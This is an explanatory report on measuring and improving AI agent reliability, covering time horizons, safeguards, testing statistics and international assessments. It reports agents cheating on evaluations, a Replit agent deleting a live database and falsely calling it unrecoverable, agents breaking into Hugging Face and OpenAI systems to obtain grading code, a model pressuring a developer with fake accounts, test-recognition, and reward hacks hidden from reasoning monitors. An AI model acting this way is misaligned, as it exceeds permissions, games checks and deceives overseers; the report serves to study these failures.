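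The two figures are now nearly equal for the strongest models on short questions. *Humanity's First Exam* reports 97.9% and 97.5% over four tries for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents have been less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Few figures are available for the newest agents on long tasks.

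### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, which it calls the time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

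METR's latest estimates come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is presumably METR's usual headline measure, the 50% horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time.

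The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio held for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon would be a little under four hours. But the ratio varies between models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5 but a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes.

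These figures are not what we would expect if errors accumulated at a steady rate. If each minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. Opus 4.5 failed on more short tasks than it would have if the risk per minute were constant, so the kind of task evidently matters as well as its length.

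Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

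METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of faulty grading, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero. Extending the curve through the two estimates for Opus 4.5 would give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is too far from most of the data to be reliable.

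### How far to trust the task lengths

Estimates of long time horizons are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set contained few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times were guesses. Even after METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, only 31 took people eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added longer tasks.

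The trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

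When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, either by exploiting bugs in the tests or by using forbidden strategies. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts, which a user would want to count as failures.

Success on METR's tasks also doesn't transfer directly to ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and the people whose times set the human baseline were new to the material. An employee who knows a project might need much less than a week for a "one-week" task. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

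In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's figures to estimate how long a task agents inside the company can complete 80% of the time. He arrived at about 12 minutes, compared with 26.7 hours when METR's trend is extrapolated to the leading models of September. Both numbers are Naam's own reconstructions, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by measurement error alone. An operator deciding how much work to give an agent would learn more from testing it on the organisation's own tasks than from METR's chart.

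### Lowering the chance of error

Software can run a model several times on each step and act only on the most common answer. With three votes per step, a 1% error rate falls to about 0.03% if the errors are independent, and a 100-step task succeeds 97% of the time instead of 37%. But if half of the errors recur on every run, voting can't remove those, and the task succeeds only about 60% of the time.

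*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. In this puzzle, the player moves discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and collected answers until one move was three votes ahead. They also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from confused reasoning.

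That puzzle suits the method unusually well because every step is tiny, has one right answer and requires knowing only the current position of the discs, and because the researchers supplied the strategy. A user can't divide a task like reorganising a company's files in this way, because the agent has to decide what the steps are. Voting must also take place before the agent acts, or it could repeat an action such as sending an email once for each vote.

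Developers can also train agents to stay within their instructions. After the Hugging Face incident described below, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, exceeded its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

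The improvement is large, but the comparison is not controlled, because the two models differ in many ways. How much a result of zero shows also depends on the number of attempts, since zero failures in 100 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. A developer that builds a test around one incident may also fix that behaviour more thoroughly than related ones.

### Asking for permission

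Many agents ask the user for approval before they take a risky action. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so this figure doesn't measure how often users missed dangerous actions. But someone who approves nearly everything may well stop reading the requests, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for finding an alternative.

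Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them were probably watching it work instead of approving each step.

Anthropic's alternative is a filter, in which a second model reviews proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, it missed nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

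Such a filter is much better than approving everything automatically, but it can't replace a careful person where mistakes would do serious harm. Like the judges in the previous section, the filter may accept the agent's mistakes if the two use similar models.

### Lowering the damage

Other safeguards limit what a mistake can do.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent works on copies of files and can access either no live systems or only approved ones. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission requests in its internal use by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox. This figure measures convenience rather than harm, but fewer requests may improve safety indirectly by letting users pay more attention to each one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations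 require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandbox into live use.

Narrow permissions have a more predictable effect, but an agent with read-only access to a database can still copy a wrong figure into a report or reveal private information.

Spending limits cap losses in the same way. If a company allows each of 200 agents to spend $50 a day, their purchases can't cost it more than $10,000 a day. Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required user confirmation. A spending limit would have helped there too, because a payment system can enforce it whatever the agent does, while the confirmation step depended on the agent asking.

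Backups limit the loss to whatever has changed since the last copy, provided the agent can't delete the copies too. Undo functions are faster but cover fewer kinds of action. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy classified only 0.8% of agents' actions, such as emailing a customer, as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would still take about eight that nobody could reverse. The estimate also relied on a language model to judge which actions were irreversible.

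There seems to be no published controlled comparison of how much narrow permissions, spending limits or backups reduce the harm from agents' mistakes. The main argument for them is that they make some kinds of harm impossible, which is a good argument as long as the limits hold and cover the right things.

### Three incidents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, as Business Insider and other outlets reported. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the agent, had told it not to make changes without permission. That instruction was the only thing protecting the data, because the test database was not separated from the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then promised to separate them.

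Restoring the data worked better. The agent had told Lemkin that this was impossible, but he tried it and succeeded. A user who had believed the agent would have lost recoverable data, so people need a way to check and restore backups without going through the agent.

In the second case, agents had access to the real internet. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Restrictions existed, but in most cases Claude worked around one instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a form of isolation these tests had lacked.

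Monitoring was also too slow. In one of the cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated it as spam, so it apparently did little harm. But Fortune reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". An undo function is of little use when errors go undetected for that long.

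OpenAI's measures to isolate its agents were insufficient. In July 2026, agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

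Some agents also reached OpenAI's own systems. The company said that five of them ran commands on its research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

In all three cases, a restriction that developers or users had expected to constrain an agent failed: an instruction at Replit, restrictions on particular actions at Anthropic, and a technical barrier at OpenAI. Technical barriers are still much stronger than instructions, but developers have to test them against agents that try hard to complete a task. Testing with an ordinary agent that gives up at the first obstacle would not have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's isolation.

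### Errors that spread between agents

The Hugging Face incident also shows how behaviour can pass from one agent to another. Some of the agents that reached OpenAI's computers built on what others had already done. The agents shared a message board, so a discovery by one became available to hundreds, whereas an agent working alone might have had to find every step itself.

Ordinary mistakes can spread in the same way. One agent might invent a sales figure, a second might use it in a forecast, and a third might order stock based on that forecast. The later agents may not have access to the original records to check the figure. If all three use the same model, the later agents may also fail to detect the wrong figure because of the correlated errors described in the previous section.

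A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a piece of work passes through ten agents, and each introduces an error into 2% of the work that reaches it free of errors. The result depends on how often each agent notices and corrects an error that it receives:

| Share of received errors that each agent corrects | Work with an error at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 80% | 2.4% |

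Agents built on the same model would probably be nearer the top of the table than agents with different weaknesses. The most reliable remedy is to let each agent check the original records, because an agent that reads only the previous agent's summary can't fill in what the summary left out.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured how the organisation of agents affects their errors on benchmark tasks. When several agents worked separately and software combined their results, errors grew 17.2-fold compared with a single agent. Having a central agent coordinate and check the others reduced the increase to 4.4-fold. However, a coordinator can pass its own mistakes to every agent at once.

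There is much less evidence from real use. The Hugging Face incident is a single case from one developer's evaluation, and it mainly shows agents sharing methods, not one agent's factual mistake spreading through a company's work. Companies rarely publish how many agents they run together, how often one corrects another, or how many errors reach a customer. Without those counts, nobody can say how often errors spread between agents in practice, or whether using different models makes this less common.

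## Whether a lower measured rate means fewer failures

A system can fail its users as often as before even if tests find fewer failures after a company adds a safeguard. The tests may have been too small to show whether the change was real, or something other than the safeguard may have lowered the measured rate.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%, which gives a simple rule:

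95% upper limit ≈ 3/*n*

A run of 300 trials with no failures rules out failure rates above about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

Most tests of AI systems are far smaller. The table shows how high the true failure rate could still be if a system got every task right:

| Test | Tasks | Upper limit after a clean run |
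|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (sound airline tasks) | 26 | 11% |
| Harvey LAB-AA | 120 | 2.5% |
| GAIA | 165 | 1.8% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | 450 | 0.7% |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | 544 | 0.55% |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | 0.05% |

Running the same tasks more often may not help much. A developer who runs 100 questions 300 times each has 30,000 results. But if the system tends to fail the same questions every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra does, those results are little more useful than 100 trials for estimating the failure rate on new questions. The upper limit on that rate is then about 3% rather than 0.01%.

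Showing that a safeguard lowered the rate takes a comparison of two groups of trials, one without the safeguard (failure rate *p*₁) and one with it (*p*₂). The number of trials needed in each group is about:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

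| Fall in the failure rate | Trials in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | 235,000 |

Every row describes a halving, but the better the system already is, the harder it becomes to prove that a safeguard helped.

Testing the system with and without the safeguard on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. If the system fails the same tasks each time, and the safeguard fixes half of those failures without causing new ones, about 800 tasks are enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. If the system fails different tasks on each run, using the same tasks gives almost no advantage.

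Grading errors increase the number of trials needed to detect a drop in failures. If an automatic grader wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures, a real drop from 0.2% to 0.1% is measured as a drop from about 1.2% to 1.1%. Detecting it then takes about 180,000 trials in each group instead of 23,500.

Testing many safeguards also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. A developer who separately tests 20 useless safeguards has about a 40% chance of seeing a statistically significant drop in failures with at least one of them.

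### Why testing can't establish very low rates

Engineers had trouble verifying very low failure rates long before language models existed. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure of a flight system per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

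Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the shortcut of building a system from several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure rates of several AI checks.

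*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that, as a rule of thumb, a program that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if there is no other strong evidence about it. The paper also considers other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and concludes that adding it still wouldn't be enough to show that a program meets the most demanding reliability targets.

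Few uses of general-purpose AI need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and a model can answer 30,000 questions in an afternoon. Checking the answers takes much longer. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need 5,000 hours. The forecasting methods described earlier can estimate the rate of rarer failures from the same number of answers, but only by making assumptions about how rare failures are distributed.

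A developer who fixes a failure can't simply add the earlier clean trials to the new ones, because the changed system needs retesting.

### When the model deserves the credit

Companies often introduce a new model and a new safeguard together. Suppose a company measures these failure rates:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| New model | 1.2% | 1.0% |

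A company that replaces the old unfiltered model with the new filtered one sees failures fall by 75%. But the filter lowers the new model's failure rate by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2 points on the old model, perhaps because the new model no longer makes the mistakes that the filter was good at catching. A published result for a safeguard may therefore be out of date even if the researchers measured it perfectly.

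A dispute about much more serious failures shows why the cause matters. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

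The review concerned catastrophic harm from misalignment, so it is not evidence about how often Claude makes everyday errors, such as inventing a citation or writing faulty code. Its reasoning about causes still applies to them. If the risk of catastrophe is low because a model isn't capable enough to do great harm, the risk may rise with the next model even if every safeguard stays in place. Everyday errors usually become less common as models become more capable. In both cases, someone who attributes the low rate to safeguards will make a bad prediction about the next model.

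### Tests that differ from real use

The benefit of a safeguard depends on the mix of tasks. On the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning removed nearly all of Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on mathematical and algorithmic questions but few of those on questions about images. Failures would fall by 88% if nine in ten questions were mathematical and the rest were about images, but by 20% if the proportions were reversed. A company that advertised the 88% figure would mislead a customer whose questions were mostly about images, even though the figure is correct for the first mix.

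Real requests can also be consistently harder than test questions, which may be why OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking made false claims more often in real ChatGPT conversations than on factual tests. Once models had seen some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified, the top score on it was little evidence of how well they would handle new code.

People may respond to a safeguard by taking more risks. Suppose a system fails on 4% of tasks and a reviewer catches 60% of the failures, so 1.6% of tasks reach customers with an error. A new safeguard halves the system's failure rate to 2%, and the company decides it no longer needs the reviewer. Now 2% of tasks reach customers with an error, up from 1.6%.

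Even if the failure rate really halves, a company that gives the system three times as much work will have 50% more failures than before.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder.

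A measured failure rate can fall because a model recognises more tests, even if it fails just as often in real use. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 5% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 1.8%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls by a third, to 1.2%, while the rate in real tasks remains 5%.

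A model's ability to recognise tests probably matters less for fabrication caused by missing knowledge, because a model that never learned a birthday can't recall it just because it recognises the test. It matters more for behaviour that the model can readily change, such as taking a shortcut, ignoring a restriction or guessing instead of declining.

METR (2026) raised the problem in its review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of sabotage. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed, mainly, about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. It thought the results might have been weakened by the model recognising that it was being tested, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

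Researchers who see the same improvement can disagree about its cause. In a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI found that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognized the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a similar difficulty with companies' alignment benchmarks, since training may have taught the models to game them.

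Believing that a situation is a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A model that believes its environment is simulated may take actions it would otherwise avoid, so a test can overstate the failure rate as well as understate it.

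Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, makes tests much harder for a model to recognise. It is less clear how to do the same for an agent that works for hours and can search its environment for signs of a test.

### Failures that go out of sight

A safeguard can also make failures harder to see without making them rarer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty meant to discourage reward hacking accidentally also affected the model's written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

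According to figures quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, the change looks like this for every 100 hacks at the start:

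| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks would have become about four times as common. Someone who checked only for hacking terms would have reported a 61% improvement while the real problem got worse. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

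Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, but that nobody knew this when the model was released because no benchmark for it existed yet. A developer who relies on reading a model's reasoning needs to know how easily the model can control it.

Ordinary errors can become harder to see without any such penalty. When GPT-5.2-thinking used web search in *HalluHard*, most of its remaining errors about research papers had genuine references. A checker that only looked up titles would therefore have recorded a much larger improvement than one that read the papers. User complaints are an even weaker measure because they leave out errors that users don't notice.

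Better detection distorts the count in the opposite direction. Suppose a system has 100 failures a month, of which the company notices 20. A new monitor cuts failures to 50 and lets the company notice 60% of them. The company now records 30 failures, up from 20, although the monitor worked, so publishing only that count would make it look worse than a company that didn't check for failures.

### Better evidence, and who supplies it

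Academics and testing companies run most of the controlled comparisons, such as Wu and colleagues' test of a security reminder and Qazi and colleagues' trial of warnings for physicians. Repeated runs have become more common. Publishing the methods also helps outsiders find errors, as they did in the Princeton tracker's formula.

Developers could learn more by comparing filtered and unfiltered answers on their own services. A company could run its filter on every request but, for a random 1%, record the filter's decision without acting on it. At a million requests a day, this would give 10,000 unfiltered answers to real users' requests, with no artificial test for the model to recognise. Someone would have to grade a sample of the answers, and the company would have to exclude cases where a failure could do serious harm. Published results of this kind seem to be rare.

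Incident reports are more useful when they state how much the systems were used. Pan and colleagues want public registries to record the number of systems in use, the hours they ran or the number of tool calls they made. Registries could use miles driven for self-driving cars, but general-purpose AI rarely has an equivalent measure.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models, so the rate is not an estimate of how often Claude would behave this way in customers' tasks.

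The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access. It later found a fourth in records the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

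| Records counted | Incidents found | One incident per |
|---|---|---|
| First search | 3 | 47,000 records |
| Records with signs of internet access | 4 | 2.3 million |
| Whole second search | 4 | 120 million |

The last figure is low partly because about 98% of those records showed no sign of internet access, so they were very unlikely to contain this kind of incident. A fair denominator includes only the occasions when the failure could have happened. These rates don't measure failures in everyday use, because the records came largely from tests and training.

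Anthropic found the fourth incident seven months after it happened, while gathering records to share with METR. Preparing for outside review can evidently reveal failures before the reviewers read the records.

AI companies give outside evaluators varying amounts of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI companies' internal agents, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR did this work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

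Jurkovic and colleagues had less information for their October review, which they based solely on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. They expected later reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

Giving evaluators wider access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but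 thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic differed, but they can't check most of the evidence behind the difference.

These assessments all concern severe risks. Outsiders who study everyday errors mostly have to test the public product, without seeing how often it fails in real conversations. Developers have access to those conversations, but the forecasts OpenAI checked against them didn't cover ordinary fabricated facts or faulty code.

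## What the international scientific assessments conclude

Governments have asked groups of scientists to combine this scattered evidence. The two best-known results are the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, and the publications of a United Nations panel. Both groups assess existing research rather than run experiments, so any weakness in that research carries over into their conclusions.

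### Who writes them

World leaders commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then goes to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Bengio and his colleagues decide which comments to accept, so AI companies can't veto a passage, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed passages in METR's October review.

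The UN General Assembly established its panel in August 2025 and appointed 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its first report as a broad consensus and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. Both groups avoid recommending policies.

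The two groups overlap. Besides Bengio, the panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel also cites that report for some of its main points, such as the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. The panel's agreement with the report is therefore only weak confirmation of the report's conclusions.

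### Fewer failures, but not few enough

Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025. Many kinds of failure, including fabrication, have become less likely, though systems still often make mistakes on complex tasks. New training methods and access to tools reduce failures but usually don't eliminate them. No combination of methods yet ensures the high reliability that critical uses require.

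The assessments list methods including training on difficult inputs, fine-tuning for factual accuracy, retrieval, sandbox trials, and monitoring of agents. The list has references but no effect sizes, so a reader can't tell how much, if at all, retrieval reduces fabrication. The discussion of reliability also doesn't state what failure rate would be low enough for a hospital or a power grid.

Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances of this kind for general-purpose AI. A system might therefore fail rarely enough for a critical use without anyone being able to show it.

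One reason is that tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave afterwards. In one study the assessments cite, models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed the change. In another study, models with strong benchmark results gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

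### The evidence behind the verdict

The main evidence on fabrication is a chart of major models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, plotted by release date using a public leaderboard from November 2025. The chart is good evidence that newer models recall more facts, and the AA-Omniscience results described earlier confirm that this trend has continued. But it compares different models rather than one model with and without a safeguard, so it can't show which safeguards caused the improvement. It also can't show the effect of retrieval, because the test measures what models can recall without looking anything up.

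The medical evidence is weaker. Bengio and colleagues write that in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They cite *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), which tested Google's Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, a version adapted to medicine. Both models date from 2022, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

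The 19% also seems to refer to incorrect or inappropriate content, not harm. It probably comes from clinicians' ratings of Med-PaLM, which found such content in 18.7% of its answers. Clinicians rated only 5.9% of its answers as potentially harmful, close to the 5.7% for answers that clinicians had written. For Flan-PaLM, incorrect content was slightly rarer, at 16.1%, but 29.7% of answers were potentially harmful. Adapting the model to medicine thus reduced potentially harmful answers by about 80% without reducing incorrect content. The two measures can change independently because an answer can be harmful due to what it omits.

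The dermatology study described earlier doesn't update the 19% figure, because it counted how many of the retrieval system CORA's answers were wrong, not how many were harmful.

Some of the evidence on code is old too. Bengio and colleagues claim that AI-generated code often includes bugs, citing a 2024 study of models translating programs between programming languages. They also claim that coding agents regularly make errors, citing a 2023 test of whether models could follow instructions for editing code. The 2026 tests described earlier support both claims much better.

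Several references in their table of reliability problems don't match the examples beside them. The entry on failing to perform mathematical calculations cites a paper about Air Canada's chatbot, and the entry on an invented airline fare policy cites one about ChatGPT as a lawyer. This looks like a numbering slip that review by many experts didn't catch, and it doesn't affect the conclusions. AI models often made the same kind of error even when they could search the web, citing real sources that didn't support their claims.

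### Earlier editions, and what has dated

An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. That edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities but still covers ordinary reliability. Two short Key Updates came out between these editions, one in October 2025 on capabilities and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management.

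Bengio and colleagues report that coding agents improved over that year, from reliably completing some tasks that take a programmer under ten minutes to some that take about half an hour. But they also report that models became better at distinguishing tests from real use, which made the evidence of improvement harder to trust.

The passage on what agents can't do is outdated. It gives planning and booking travel as an example of a task too complex for them, shortly after naming Claude 4 and ChatGPT Agent, both from 2025. By late 2026, METR's estimates suggested that the best agents could complete about half of software tasks that take a person a working week. But agents still fail more often on longer tasks, which was the reason Bengio and colleagues gave for agents' limits. Their remark that leading systems struggle to count objects in an image is also still true, since *Humanity's First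 Exam* found the same weakness in November.

Use has also grown. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. By July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the number using conversational AI at over a billion. The two counts may cover slightly different products. But if each person used AI as much as before, growth from 700 million to a billion users would cancel out a 30% fall in the failure rate.

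### The UN panel on reliability

The UN panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, has a chapter on "management, governance and reliability" that mostly concerns governance and gives no failure rates for ordinary use. Its most useful advice for measuring failures is to test the whole deployed system, including the tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone. A model that answers well in the laboratory may do badly with a poor search engine or a user who never checks its sources.

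The panel also offers an explanation of fabrication, based on an article by Bottou and Schölkopf. A language model learns ways of transforming sentences, such as changing the subject or the tense. Most of these transformations keep a sentence fluent, but far fewer keep it true. For example, replacing "Marie" with "Pierre" in the true sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" gives an equally fluent sentence that is false, because Pierre Curie was born in Paris. This explanation fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, who also calculate a minimum error rate.

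The assessments also include evidence from languages that most benchmarks ignore. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A Tigrinya-speaking patient could not rely on a low failure rate measured in English.

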